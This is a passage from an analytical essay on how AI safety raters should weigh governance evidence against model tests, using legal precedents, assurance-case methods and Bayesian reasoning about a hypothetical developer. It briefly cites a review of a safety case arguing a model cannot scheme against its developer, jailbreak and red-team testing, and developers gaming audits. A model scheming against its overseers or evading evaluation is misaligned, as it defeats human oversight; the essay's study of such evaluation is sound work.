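In other settings, the law openly rewards good process. Federal judges usually set a convicted organisation's fine using guidelines that combine a base amount with a culpability score. The score starts at 5 and falls by 3 if the organisation had an effective compliance and ethics programme at the time of the offence. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, this reduction lowers the recommended range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. An organisation can earn the reduction even though its programme failed to prevent the crime, but the programme must have been reasonably designed, implemented and enforced. The organisation loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence.

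In a 2022 review of the sentencing guidelines, the US Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since the 1992 fiscal year had received the reduction for an effective compliance programme. Almost 90% had no compliance programme at all.

The count shows that judges don't give the credit to every organisation with a policy manual, but it can't show that effective programmes are rare among companies in general. Companies with good programmes may be missing from the count because they commit fewer crimes, or because prosecutors consider compliance when deciding whether to charge a company or settle without a conviction. The credit also reflects how much blame the organisation deserves. It doesn't imply that a good compliance programme reduced the losses of the people the company defrauded. The credit is therefore a good precedent for giving Larkfield credit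 in a developer rating, but a poor one for raising its model's grade.

The EU's AI Act goes further, because a company can benefit before anything has gone wrong. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, covering risk management and documentation as well as accuracy and cybersecurity. European standards bodies write technical standards, known as harmonised standards, to match these requirements. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A similar presumption is available for general-purpose models.

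This is a counterexample to the disqualifier-only rule, because some of the requirements concern process. It is also more generous than conditional credit, because providers of most types of high-risk system assess their own conformity. For certain biometric systems, providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply the standards. Otherwise, they must go to an outside body.

The provider gains a presumption that it has met the Act's requirements, which is narrower than a presumption that its system is safe. If a national authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to deal with the danger. The EU needs the presumption because companies have to know in advance what will satisfy a regulator. A rater has no duty to give companies that certainty, so it could report conformity with a standard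 on a separate line without changing the grade.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is another kind of counterexample, because it limits how safety measures can be used against the company that took them. If Larkfield adds a filter after its model has harmed someone, the injured person can't use the new filter to prove Larkfield was negligent or the old version was defective. The court may admit evidence of the filter for other purposes, such as showing that a filter was feasible if Larkfield denies this. One reason for the rule is that companies might otherwise put off repairs. Another is that a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault, since careful companies also make changes after accidents they couldn't have foreseen.

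A rater who lowers grades for bad process evidence should make a similar exception for repairs. The harm belongs in the incident record and can count against the model, but the repair should not lower the grade further. The rater should use new tests to decide whether the repaired version deserves a better grade.

### What the burden of proof leaves open

A burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the decision-maker is still in doubt after weighing all the evidence. It doesn't determine how much weight any piece of evidence deserves. So even if developers should have to prove their systems safe, and policies are only the developer's word, it doesn't follow that policies should count for nothing.

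In the earlier example, the 60 jailbreaks left a 74% chance that Larkfield's model met the requirement for a C. Suppose Larkfield must show a 95% chance, and an independent auditor confirms that it ran thousands of its own attacks before release and fixed the faults they exposed. One rater might think this raises the chance to 80%, and Larkfield would still fail. Another might put it at 96%, and Larkfield would pass. Both raters place the burden of proof on Larkfield, but they disagree about how much evidence its testing and fixes provide.

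The disqualifier-only rule therefore needs a further premise. An advocate could argue that good process evidence hardly distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. That is a factual claim, and it may be true of pledges but false of testing routines. The advocate could also argue that outsiders can't test a company's account of itself. The same concern was behind the hearsay rule, but it matters much less when somebody has checked the account. A third argument is that credit for documents would lead companies to improve their documents instead of their models. If so, that could justify refusing credit even to informative documents, much as courts exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident partly to avoid discouraging such repairs.

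The burden of proof does support the more modest rule that raters should not settle remaining doubts about a system in the developer's favour. All three scoring rules are compatible with this, because even a rater using additive scoring could require strong proof before awarding points for a document.

A rater also needs to decide who must prove that a developer broke its word, because a disqualifier-only rule lowers grades for breaches. If Larkfield had to disprove every accusation, a competitor could damage its rating with a rumour. A fairer rule would first require some evidence from the accuser, such as a release date earlier than the date of a test Larkfield had promised to run before release. Larkfield, which holds the records, would then have to produce a dated result or an explanation. If it produced neither, the rater could presume the test came too late and apply the cap.

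## Placing governance evidence in the safety argument

A policy's weight is easier to judge when someone has to say what the policy is evidence for. Under additive scoring, Larkfield's whistleblowing policy earns points for being a good policy. In an assurance case, Larkfield would have to name the claim about its model that the policy supports, and a reviewer could ask whether that claim would still be justified if nobody followed the policy.

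### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with one main claim. The writer breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, measurement or record to support. Arguments explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and why each piece of evidence establishes the claim above it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study a case whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is supported only if two smaller claims both hold: that the system would not help people carry out conventional attacks, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

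A safety case can only organise reasons that already exist for thinking a system is safe. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) warn that such reasons may be impossible to find after a machine learning system has been built, because it lacks the kind of design that would supply them. Safety cases for AI models therefore rely heavily on tests.

Suppose Larkfield claims that its current model, with the filters on, doesn't give novices useful help with a cyberattack. Specifically, it claims that access to the model raises a novice's chance of breaking into a small company's network by less than 10 percentage points. Its staff recruit 200 novices and ask them to break into a practice network. Of the 100 who can use the model, 12 get in, compared with 11 of the 100 who have only a search engine. The argument linking this result to the claim is that the novices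 resemble the people Larkfield is worried about and the practice network resembles a real one.

### Three kinds of defeater

Engineers borrowed their classification of defeaters from the theory of argument. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* distinguishes attacks on a conclusion, a premise and an inference, and each has a counterpart in Larkfield's case.

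A **rebutting defeater** is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a university might repeat the trial and find that the model raises novices' success rate by 30 points.

An **undermining defeater** is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the novices may have used last year's model, in which case the figures don't apply to the current one.

An **undercutting defeater** is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The trial's figures may be accurate, but if the novices had only two hours and real attackers have weeks, the trial is no longer a good reason to believe the claim, though the claim could still be true.

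Usage varies a little. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recognise only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and count insufficient evidence as undercutting.

### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation is a way of writing a safety case by listing reasons to doubt a claim and trying to remove them, whereas most safety cases collect reasons to believe it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University, set out the basis of the method in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), drawing on an idea they trace to Francis Bacon. The writer states a claim, lists the ways it could be false, and looks for evidence that rules out each one. The writer then asks what could be wrong with that evidence and with the inference drawn from it, and continues until any further doubt would be far-fetched. The doubts that remain are called residual doubt.

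Their worked example is the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Expert reviewers found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. This evidence is open to six doubts: the experts may have reviewed an old design, the review process may have been deficient, the logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, the users may have been untypical, and the conditions may have been untypical. The engineers eliminate all but the last two and express their confidence as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". This is the number of doubts eliminated, not a two-thirds probability that the claim is true.

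One of the four eliminated doubts is about governance. The engineers dismiss the worry that the review was deficient because the reviewers followed accepted practice. This process evidence raises the count of eliminated doubts from 3|6 to 4|6.

A rater should not turn these counts into points, because awarding points for each cleared doubt would be additive scoring. A developer could list ten trivial doubts about its paperwork, clear them all and move from 4|6 to 14|16 without resolving the two serious doubts. Goodenough and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing mainly on the doubts that remain.

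The method also depends on where the writer stops arguing. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, describe a symbol, "Assumed OK", for doubts whose answer seems too obvious to need more argument. Larkfield could attach it to the doubt about whether its testers were competent, and a reviewer would have to notice that nobody had checked.

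### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, keeps the positive argument and adds a compulsory search for defeaters. A writer who follows it has to do five things:

1. State each claim as something that can be true or false.
2. Ask whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio makes.
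3. Close the gaps in the reasoning, so that the smaller claims would guarantee the larger one if they were all true.
4. Search for defeaters and refute each one, if necessary by changing the system or the case.
5. Record any doubt that remains, estimate its risk, and decide openly whether to accept it.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the second step with an oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a program's output is correct. In their example, engineers validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation does not show that testers can rely on the oracle for the parts that changed.

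Governance evidence usually enters the argument at the third step, where the writer closes a gap by adding a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the reasoning to work. For example, a case that relies on a list of hazards needs a side-claim that a competent team drew up the list using accepted practice. Evidence about the team's training supports this side-claim but doesn't make any hazard on the list less dangerous.

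The fifth step is necessary because nobody can refute every doubt. Engineers may design a system to survive two faults and have good reason to expect no more, but a third could still occur. They should then multiply the likelihood of a third fault by the harm it would do, and record whether they accept the resulting risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when its writers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. An indefeasible case can include known risks that somebody has examined and accepted, but it can't leave a doubt unconsidered.

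A safety argument can combine the two methods. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software that supports both and allows defeaters to be raised against other defeaters. For example, if a critic objects that Larkfield tested the wrong version, Larkfield can answer with a version record, and the critic can then question the record.

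AI developers have not always completed the last step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developer's intentions. DeepMind had identified defeaters itself and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind regarded the remaining risks as acceptable. They also noted that the case did not analyze how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed. They recommend that reviewers check whether someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from each remaining defeater.

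Developers can dismiss a doubt about a safety argument without refuting it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting such doubts, or defeaters, including a recorded reason for dismissing one. They warn that poor documentation makes it possible to game audits and project false confidence. Without a recorded reason, a rater who sees only the finished case can't tell whether the developer refuted a doubt or dismissed it because it was inconvenient.

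### Certifying the process or the product

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether to certify how people build a program or how the program behaves. The dispute began with a shortage of evidence much like the one AI raters face. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, a function at the highest of four safety levels may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours of continuous operation. Testing before release can usually demonstrate a failure rate of only about one in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Some aircraft software has a target of one failure in a billion flying hours, which a 1991 estimate said would take 114,155 years of testing to demonstrate.

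The standards therefore prescribed a development process, with more rigorous design, review and testing where a failure would be more dangerous. A developer who followed it could claim adequate assurance. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) object in *Software safety* that there is "a large inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate. Good methods don't necessarily produce software that meets its target, and a direct link between the two is almost impossible to justify. John McDermid, their colleague at the University of York, had earlier concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes led to fewer failures, though he accepted that his assessment was not conclusive. The aircraft software standard, DO-178B, itself told engineers not to infer a failure rate from the level of process they had followed.

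In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) compare pacemakers with baby walkers to argue for certifying products. To find out whether a baby walker is safe, a regulator publishes tests for baby walkers and runs them, rather than studying the manufacturer's development process. Wassyng and colleagues found it strange that regulators judged pacemakers by generic standards for software processes.

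They don't think testing products solves everything. Early tests of baby walkers measured how easily a stationary walker tipped over, and could not have shown whether a baby would fall down stairs. Regulators added tests with moving walkers, and Canada eventually banned walkers altogether. An AI benchmark can have the same weakness as the tipping test, which is a reason to write a better benchmark. The manufacturer's design-review minutes would not have revealed the danger of stairs either, unless somebody at the company had thought of it.

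The Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario shows how a development process can support an argument about the product itself. Its shutdown system was the first in Canada controlled by software, and in 1988 the regulator asked for mathematical proofs that the software was correct. The operator delivered more than twenty large binders of proofs. When it later redesigned the software, it built a development process that would generate such proofs, and asked the regulator beforehand to comment on what it planned to deliver. The regulator wanted to understand the process, but its main job was to evaluate what the process produced.

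Habli and colleagues give process a similar supporting role. If a developer relies on black-box testing, in which testers see only a program's inputs and outputs, a reviewer should ask whether the testers were independent of the designers, chose their tests systematically, and can trace each safety requirement to a test. The answers affect how far the reviewer can trust the test results, even results that look strong. But Habli and colleagues insist that good methods should not count directly towards meeting the required failure rate. They also think the process should be as rigorous as the safety argument requires, so the tests it relies on most deserve the closest scrutiny.

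Placing governance evidence in the safety argument resolves much of the dispute, because it gives process a role without treating it as a substitute for behaviour. The rater then looks for the governance facts that each test result depends on, instead of giving Larkfield's governance a separate score.

### How governance failures attack a test

Suppose the log of Larkfield's trial is missing. Nobody can then confirm which version of the model the novices used, or whether staff excluded unfavorable results. The missing log is an undermining defeater because it gives a reason to doubt the figures without showing that they are wrong.

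Barrett and colleagues explain that under Assurance 2.0, if investigators can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it attacks becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main one. Unsupported does not mean false. Without the log or a replacement, Larkfield's model should therefore go back to being unrated for cyberattacks.

Now suppose Larkfield finds the log but learns that the person who ran the trial knew little about hacking or language models. The tester may have given the novices poor instructions, so they never discovered what the model could do. The figures are accurate, but this is an undercutting defeater because a weak test can produce a reassuring result even when the model is dangerous. The tester's inexperience would matter much less if the model had helped 40 novices break in, because a better test would probably not have made it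 look safer.

An overridden release gate is harder to interpret. Larkfield's framework says that the head of safety must approve each release, and the chief executive released this model without that approval. The effect on the claim depends on the reason:

- If the head of safety had seen the model give novices substantial help, there may be a rebutting defeater in the company's files.
- If the trial was unfinished, or engineers changed the model after it, the override undermines the evidence.
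- If the trial was complete and the head of safety was merely on holiday, the result for this version stands. But Larkfield can no longer rely on the gate to support claims about its next version.

A rater who lowers every grade by the same amount for a broken commitment would miss these differences. A uniform penalty might still be justified as a deterrent, but that justification concerns incentives, not how safe the model is.

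Small doubts about governance can greatly reduce confidence in a safety case with many parts. Barrett and colleagues looked at a fragment of a cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that developers could reach such levels, especially for judgements about the future. The figure assumes that the components are independent and that the case has no alternative lines of support, so a second trial by another team could lower the requirement.

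### Whether clearing a doubt raises confidence

The strict disqualifier-only rule, under which good process evidence can never raise a rating, seems to contradict eliminative argumentation, one of the methods its supporters might borrow from. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, if Larkfield proves that its tester was an expert, that removes a doubt, and confidence in its claim goes up.

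They could reply that clearing the doubt only restores what the trial would have supported if nobody had questioned it. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly distinguish direct evidence, which shows that software meets a safety goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is sound. Staff competence and version control are backing evidence. To meet a goal more demanding than the direct evidence can support, a developer needs a third type, reinforcement evidence, which is also about the product. The safety record of similar systems in service is an example. Backing evidence is normally necessary, but it cannot replace reinforcement evidence.

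If Larkfield's trial was sound and the rater had no prior view, there is about a 98% chance that the model raises novices' success rate by less than 10 points. Suppose the rater thinks there is only a 70% chance that the trial was sound, because the log is missing, and would put the claim at 50% if the trial were worthless. The rater's overall confidence in the claim is then 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 84%. A complete and convincing log would raise it to 98%, but no log could raise it further. A larger trial could raise that limit. With 1,000 novices in each group and the same success rates, it would be over 99.9%.

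The same log would lower Larkfield's rating if the trial had gone badly. Suppose 35 novices had broken in with the model's help and 11 without it. Without the log, the rater would put the claim at about 15%, and the figure would be that high mostly because the trial might have been worthless. With the log, it would fall to about 1%. Evidence that a test is reliable moves the rating towards the test result, whether that raises or lowers it. An additive scheme would award points for a complete log whatever the trial found.

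The reply is right that there is a ceiling, but wrong if it means that confidence doesn't rise, since confidence rose from 84% to 98%. Whether the rating also rises depends on where the rater started. Suppose the trial is worth 50 points if sound. If a rater awards all 50 immediately and deducts points only when somebody finds a fault, process evidence can never raise the rating. If the rater instead awards 40 until somebody verifies the trial, verification raises the rating to 50. The first approach follows the disqualifier-only rule to the letter, but only by giving Larkfield the benefit of the doubt about a trial that nobody has checked. The second is better if the burden of persuasion is on developers. The defensible version of the rule is therefore that process evidence may not raise a rating above what the direct evidence would support if that evidence were sound.

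Safety engineers have not settled whether refuting a defeater should merely restore the original confidence or increase it, and Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. Diemert and Weber (2025) take a middle position in *Certus*, their language for describing confidence in assurance cases. In their worked example, refuting a single defeater can raise confidence in a claim to "high" but not to "very high", because they think confidence can rise only so far without further supporting evidence. That limit is too generous for a safety rating. If Larkfield had never run a trial, proof that its testers were experts should not change confidence in the claim. Diemert and Weber present the limit as an intuition, and say there is little empirical evidence that existing numerical methods give trustworthy results. The percentages for Larkfield likewise illustrate the structure of the argument,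 and a rater should not publish such figures as measurements.

### Governance as a guide to other evidence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole companies. They propose that independent auditors with access to confidential material should check developers' safety claims. They argue that auditors may miss errors or deception unless they know who is responsible for what, how the company produces its documents, and what incentives the writers have. Information about governance, they write, "helps indicate how much to trust other kinds of information".

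Suppose Larkfield gives an auditor two reassuring reports with identical figures. The first report's writer would lose a bonus if the release were delayed, while the second's reports to the board and is paid the same either way. The second report deserves more trust. The auditor might have to interview staff to learn about the bonus, because a published framework would probably not mention it.

Brundage and colleagues also treat weak governance as a clue to weaknesses in the system. If Larkfield has no policy for models that only its own staff use, nobody may have tested the safeguards on those models. Interviews with staff may reveal a habit of cutting corners, which helps the auditor decide where to look. Such clues are reasons to investigate, and what the auditor finds should count for more than the clues themselves. Their absence is less informative, because a company can have a policy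 on every subject and still have a faulty filter.

Confirming that a company followed its process is useful in combination with a test. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. In their example of a second-level conclusion, the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release gate for this deployment. The reproduced tests are direct evidence. Confirming that the company followed the gate removes the doubt that arose when Larkfield's chief executive ignored the head of safety. If the auditor had confirmed only the gate, a rater would know that Larkfield had followed its rules, but not whether the model helps attackers.

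### Claims that depend on the process itself

The ceiling applies when governance evidence backs up a test of the model. Some safety claims are partly about what the company will do, and a process can help make them true. Suppose Larkfield claims that it would shut down a dangerous model within an hour. A successful drill is evidence for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the drill is not representative if the company might not follow its protocol in a real emergency. Records of earlier emergencies would then support the claim directly, because it is about how Larkfield's staff behave.

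Security is another example. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company with a well-protected public service can still guard its stored model weights badly. A thief who copied the weights could run Larkfield's model without any filters, and the trial with the filters on wouldn't measure that danger. If the rating covers stolen copies, the rater needs evidence about who can reach the weights and how Larkfield guards them. That evidence can raise the rating for this part of the claim, but a security policy alone can't establish that part. A failed attempt by an outside team to steal the weights would be much better evidence.

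Monitoring can also make other evidence usable. Larkfield might report that it found no serious cyberattacks by its users in six months. This is useful evidence of how the model behaves in practice if staff searched systematically and could recognise an attack, but it means very little if they reviewed only a handful of conversations. If the search was sound, the rater may give credit for the record, up to what six months of well-monitored use can show, but shouldn't give further credit for the monitoring policy that produced it.

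## Estimating how far a document should move the rating

A document could also be informative without backing up any test. If developers that publish safety frameworks tend to have safer models, learning that Larkfield has published one is a reason to think its model is more likely to be safe, even if nobody at Larkfield consulted the framework while testing the model. How much more likely depends on how strong the tendency is.

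### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It works with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. To get the new odds, the rater multiplies the starting odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

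Suppose a rater calls a developer safe if its current model meets a stated standard, and gives Larkfield a 50% chance of being safe before reading anything. Suppose also that 90% of safe developers and 80% of unsafe ones publish a framework. These figures are invented, as are all those below for developers and their controls. A published framework has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the rater's estimate from 50% to about 53%. A missing framework has a likelihood ratio of 10/20, or 0.5, which lowers the estimate from 50% to about 33%.

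Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 100 safe and 100 unsafe developers, 170 publish a framework, and 90 of those (53%) are safe. Of the 30 that don't publish one, 10 (33%) are safe.

### Why presence must count if absence does

Under the disqualifier-only rule, a missing framework lowers the rating but a published one never raises it. As a description of what the rater should believe, this is inconsistent. The rater's estimate before looking has to be a weighted average of the two estimates that looking could produce:

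P(safe) = P(safe | framework) × P(framework) + P(safe | no framework) × P(no framework)

By the law of total probability, the rater's estimate before checking for a framework must equal the average of the two possible estimates afterward, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In the example, that average is 53% × 0.85 + 33% × 0.15, which is 50%. The average lies between the two estimates, so if finding no framework would take the estimate below 50%, finding one must take it above 50%, as long as the rater thought both outcomes were possible.

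Eliezer Yudkowsky named this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The essay opens with a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and complained in 1631 about how courts reasoned. The courts took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. A rater who attributes a missing framework to carelessness and a published one to public relations reasons in much the same way.

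The two changes needn't be the same size, however. Most developers in the example have a framework, so finding one adds only 3 points, while finding none subtracts 17. The more common a document is, the less having it should raise the rating. If every safe developer and 95% of unsafe ones published a framework, a missing framework would prove that a developer was unsafe, but a published one would raise the estimate only from 50% to 51%. A rater could ignore that one point and lose almost nothing, so the disqualifier-only rule is a good approximation for documents that nearly every developer has. Frameworks may not be common enough yet, since four of the nine companies in the summer AI Safety Index had none.

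The same reasoning applies to broken promises. Suppose the rater searches the public record and finds a breach at 5 of the 90 safe developers with frameworks and at 30 of the 80 unsafe ones. A developer with a known breach then has only a 14% chance of being safe. Of the 135 developers with a framework and no known breach, 85 are safe, which is 63%. If finding a breach counts against a developer, finding none in a search that could have found one must count in its favour.

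### What makes some evidence stronger

Publishing a framework takes little effort, so unsafe developers do it almost as often as safe ones. A verified control may distinguish them better. Suppose auditors look for a release gate that staff actually use, and find one at 70% of safe developers and 20% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so finding the gate raises the estimated probability that a developer is safe from 50% to about 78%.

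| Evidence | Safe developers that have it | Unsafe developers that have it | Estimate if present | Estimate if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Checked release gate | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

Fewer safe developers have the gate than have a framework, but the gate is much stronger evidence of safety because so few unsafe developers have it. A rater who asks only whether safe developers tend to have a document is ignoring the other half of the ratio, which is how often unsafe developers have it.

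Tests of models have to meet the same requirement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure of this campaign would be about as reassuring as 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark where the high-risk model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would be no evidence of which kind had been tested.

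Likelihood ratios for documents are hard to measure. A researcher would have to compare how often developers already known to be safe and those known to be unsafe have frameworks, and raters who knew which developers were safe would have little need for the frameworks.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Larkfield has ten documents, including a framework, a whistleblowing policy and several pledges, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125. A rater who multiplies the ten ratios gets about 3.2, which lifts the estimate from 50% to about 76%. Ten documents that a policy team could write in a few months would then raise the estimate almost as much as the checked release gate.

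Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the documents are independent among safe developers and among unsafe ones, meaning that within each group, having one document makes having another no more likely. That is implausible, because a company with a policy team will probably have most of the ten documents and a company without one will have few. In the extreme case where any developer that publishes one document publishes all ten, the whole set has the same ratio as a single document, and the estimate should stay at 53%. For each further document, the rater should estimate how much more often safe developers have it than unsafe ones, counting only developers that have the earlier documents.

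Treating documents as independent causes a larger error when they are missing. If a rater gives each of ten missing documents a separate likelihood ratio of 0.5, the estimated probability that the system is safe falls from 50% to about 0.1%. A startup would look almost certain to be unsafe only because it hasn't hired anyone to write policies. So a disqualifier-only scheme that deducts separately for each missing document needs the same care as an additive scheme that awards points for each one provided.

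Assuming that failures are independent can greatly change an estimate of risk. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three separately written programs that vote on every decision, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Separate teams can make the same mistake when a problem is hard. Ten documents may likewise not be independent evidence if one policy team wrote them all.

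### Failures too rare for tests to find

The strongest case for giving documents positive credit starts from a limit on testing. If a model fails in a proportion p of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A failure rate of about 3/n would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons as a caution about reports of operations without complications.

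If 60 jailbreak attempts all fail against a model, the true success rate could still be as high as 5%. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case that set its limit at a yearly chance of one in ten million. Testing that limit directly would take about 30 million years of independent deployments, which nobody can observe. According to Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, about 5,000 clean tests are enough to claim a failure rate of one in a thousand with 99% confidence, but testers who have found 10 bugs need closer to 20,000 clean tests afterwards.

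Cheap computing is only a partial solution. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but point out that the test equipment and the means of judging each result then become sources of doubt. An AI developer could run three million prompts automatically, but it would also need a way of recognising harmful answers that almost never misses one. The prompts would also need to be independent trials, and three million rewordings of a few hundred questions would not be.

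For very rare harms, a test can be weaker evidence than even a mediocre document. Kaur gives the example of a rater using a 520-prompt benchmark to judge whether a model causes some harm once in 100,000 prompts or half as often. If the rater starts out 50% confident in the lower rate, a clean result would raise that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Larkfield's framework, with its invented ratio of 1.125, would raise it by 3 points. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts wouldn't double the odds in the model's favour if the higher of the two rates were below about one in 70,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence to certify models.

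Engineers of critical software have faced this problem for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. If engineers need even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, they practically have to believe it is reliable before the test begins. The quality of the development process is an obvious possible source of that belief.

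The aircraft software standard relies on process because none of the techniques examined for estimating the probability of remaining errors could be trusted at the level required.

### Using process to set the starting point

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, develop a cautious way of combining evidence about process with test results. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence strongly supports, such as a 50% chance that the software fails no more than once in a million uses, and leaves open how bad the software might be otherwise. That evidence can include the team's expertise and the quality of its process, along with earlier successful operation and detailed analysis of the code. The final assessment is the least favourable conclusion that any set of starting beliefs consistent with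 the assessor's statement would support after testing.

Suppose the software passes 10,000 tests. With a starting belief of 50%, the formula gives at least an 82% chance that the next 10,000 uses will go without failure. If the process evidence justified a starting belief of 90%, that minimum would be 96%. An assessor who kept the starting belief at 50% would need about 100,000 clean tests to reach 96%. With no starting belief, the minimum is zero, however many tests the software has passed.

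In this example, good evidence about the process is worth 90,000 tests, which is a clear argument for positive credit. But the formula takes the 50% or the 90% as given, so a rater must justify that number before giving the credit. Salako and Muhammad also warn that the results can change significantly if failures are even slightly correlated, as an AI model's failures often will be when users copy a successful jailbreak.

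### Why a gap in testing doesn't strengthen a document

Critics of process-based certification deny that anyone can justify such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the aircraft standard as requiring a very low failure rate and, because nobody can prove that rate, resorting to "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called this a caricature. Others agreed that proof was infeasible but concluded that the standard was right not to ask for it.

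By Bayes' rule, the critics are right on the main point. If a test is too small to reveal anything about a rare harm, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result barely changes the estimate. The document's likelihood ratio stays the same, so a framework that would have moved the estimate from 50% to 53% alongside a good test still moves it only to 53% when there is no test. The framework then makes up a larger share of the rater's evidence, but only because there is less evidence overall.

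A development process with a perfect record would give some support, though less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a process succeed on all n of its projects. That observer should put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 in a row to reach 99%. They think even this is probably too generous, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Adding a long failure-free test increases confidence, but not dramatically. AI developers don't have a comparable record, because success here means that a finished product achieved the very low failure rate that nobody can measure in advance.

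The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) agrees with Habli and colleagues about process, saying that the correlation between better processes and better software is "not sufficiently strong to provide evidence of dependability". The Council didn't think testing was sufficient either, and wanted developers to also analyse the software itself, including with mathematical proofs. AI raters mostly can't use this solution, because nobody yet has a way to prove that a large language model will refuse every dangerous request.

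The best evidence on the other side is that aviation software has an excellent safety record. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, reply that the standards may not be the cause, since careful developers might both follow the standards and write safe software. Burdensome processes do seem to go with more dependable software, but Jackson similarly suggests that this may be because companies that follow them attract meticulous, risk-averse people.

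This reply is a better objection to requiring a process than to using it as evidence. If careful companies have strict processes, a strict process is a sign of a careful company, whether or not it prevents faults. A rater can use that correlation while it lasts, although rewarding the document may weaken it. A stronger objection is that nobody has measured the correlation. Graydon and Holloway say it would be hard to measure accurately, partly because the failures are rare.

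The argument is also harder to apply to AI. Littlewood and Strigini note that good practice aims to prevent or remove all faults, so it is evidence that a program may have none, but not that it fails at a particular low rate. That evidence can be useful for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but one in fifteen jailbreaks works on Larkfield's model, so it clearly has faults.

The argument from rare failures also doesn't apply to that jailbreak rate, because tests measure common failures well. On Kaur's figures, if a harm occurs once in 100 prompts, fewer than 500 prompts without a failure can shift the odds tenfold. Documents could therefore raise, at most, the part of a rating that covers rare and catastrophic harms. A rater who finds the tests for those harms too weak can ask for red-teaming that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones, or can publish the failure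 rate that the tests rule out and leave the rest unrated.

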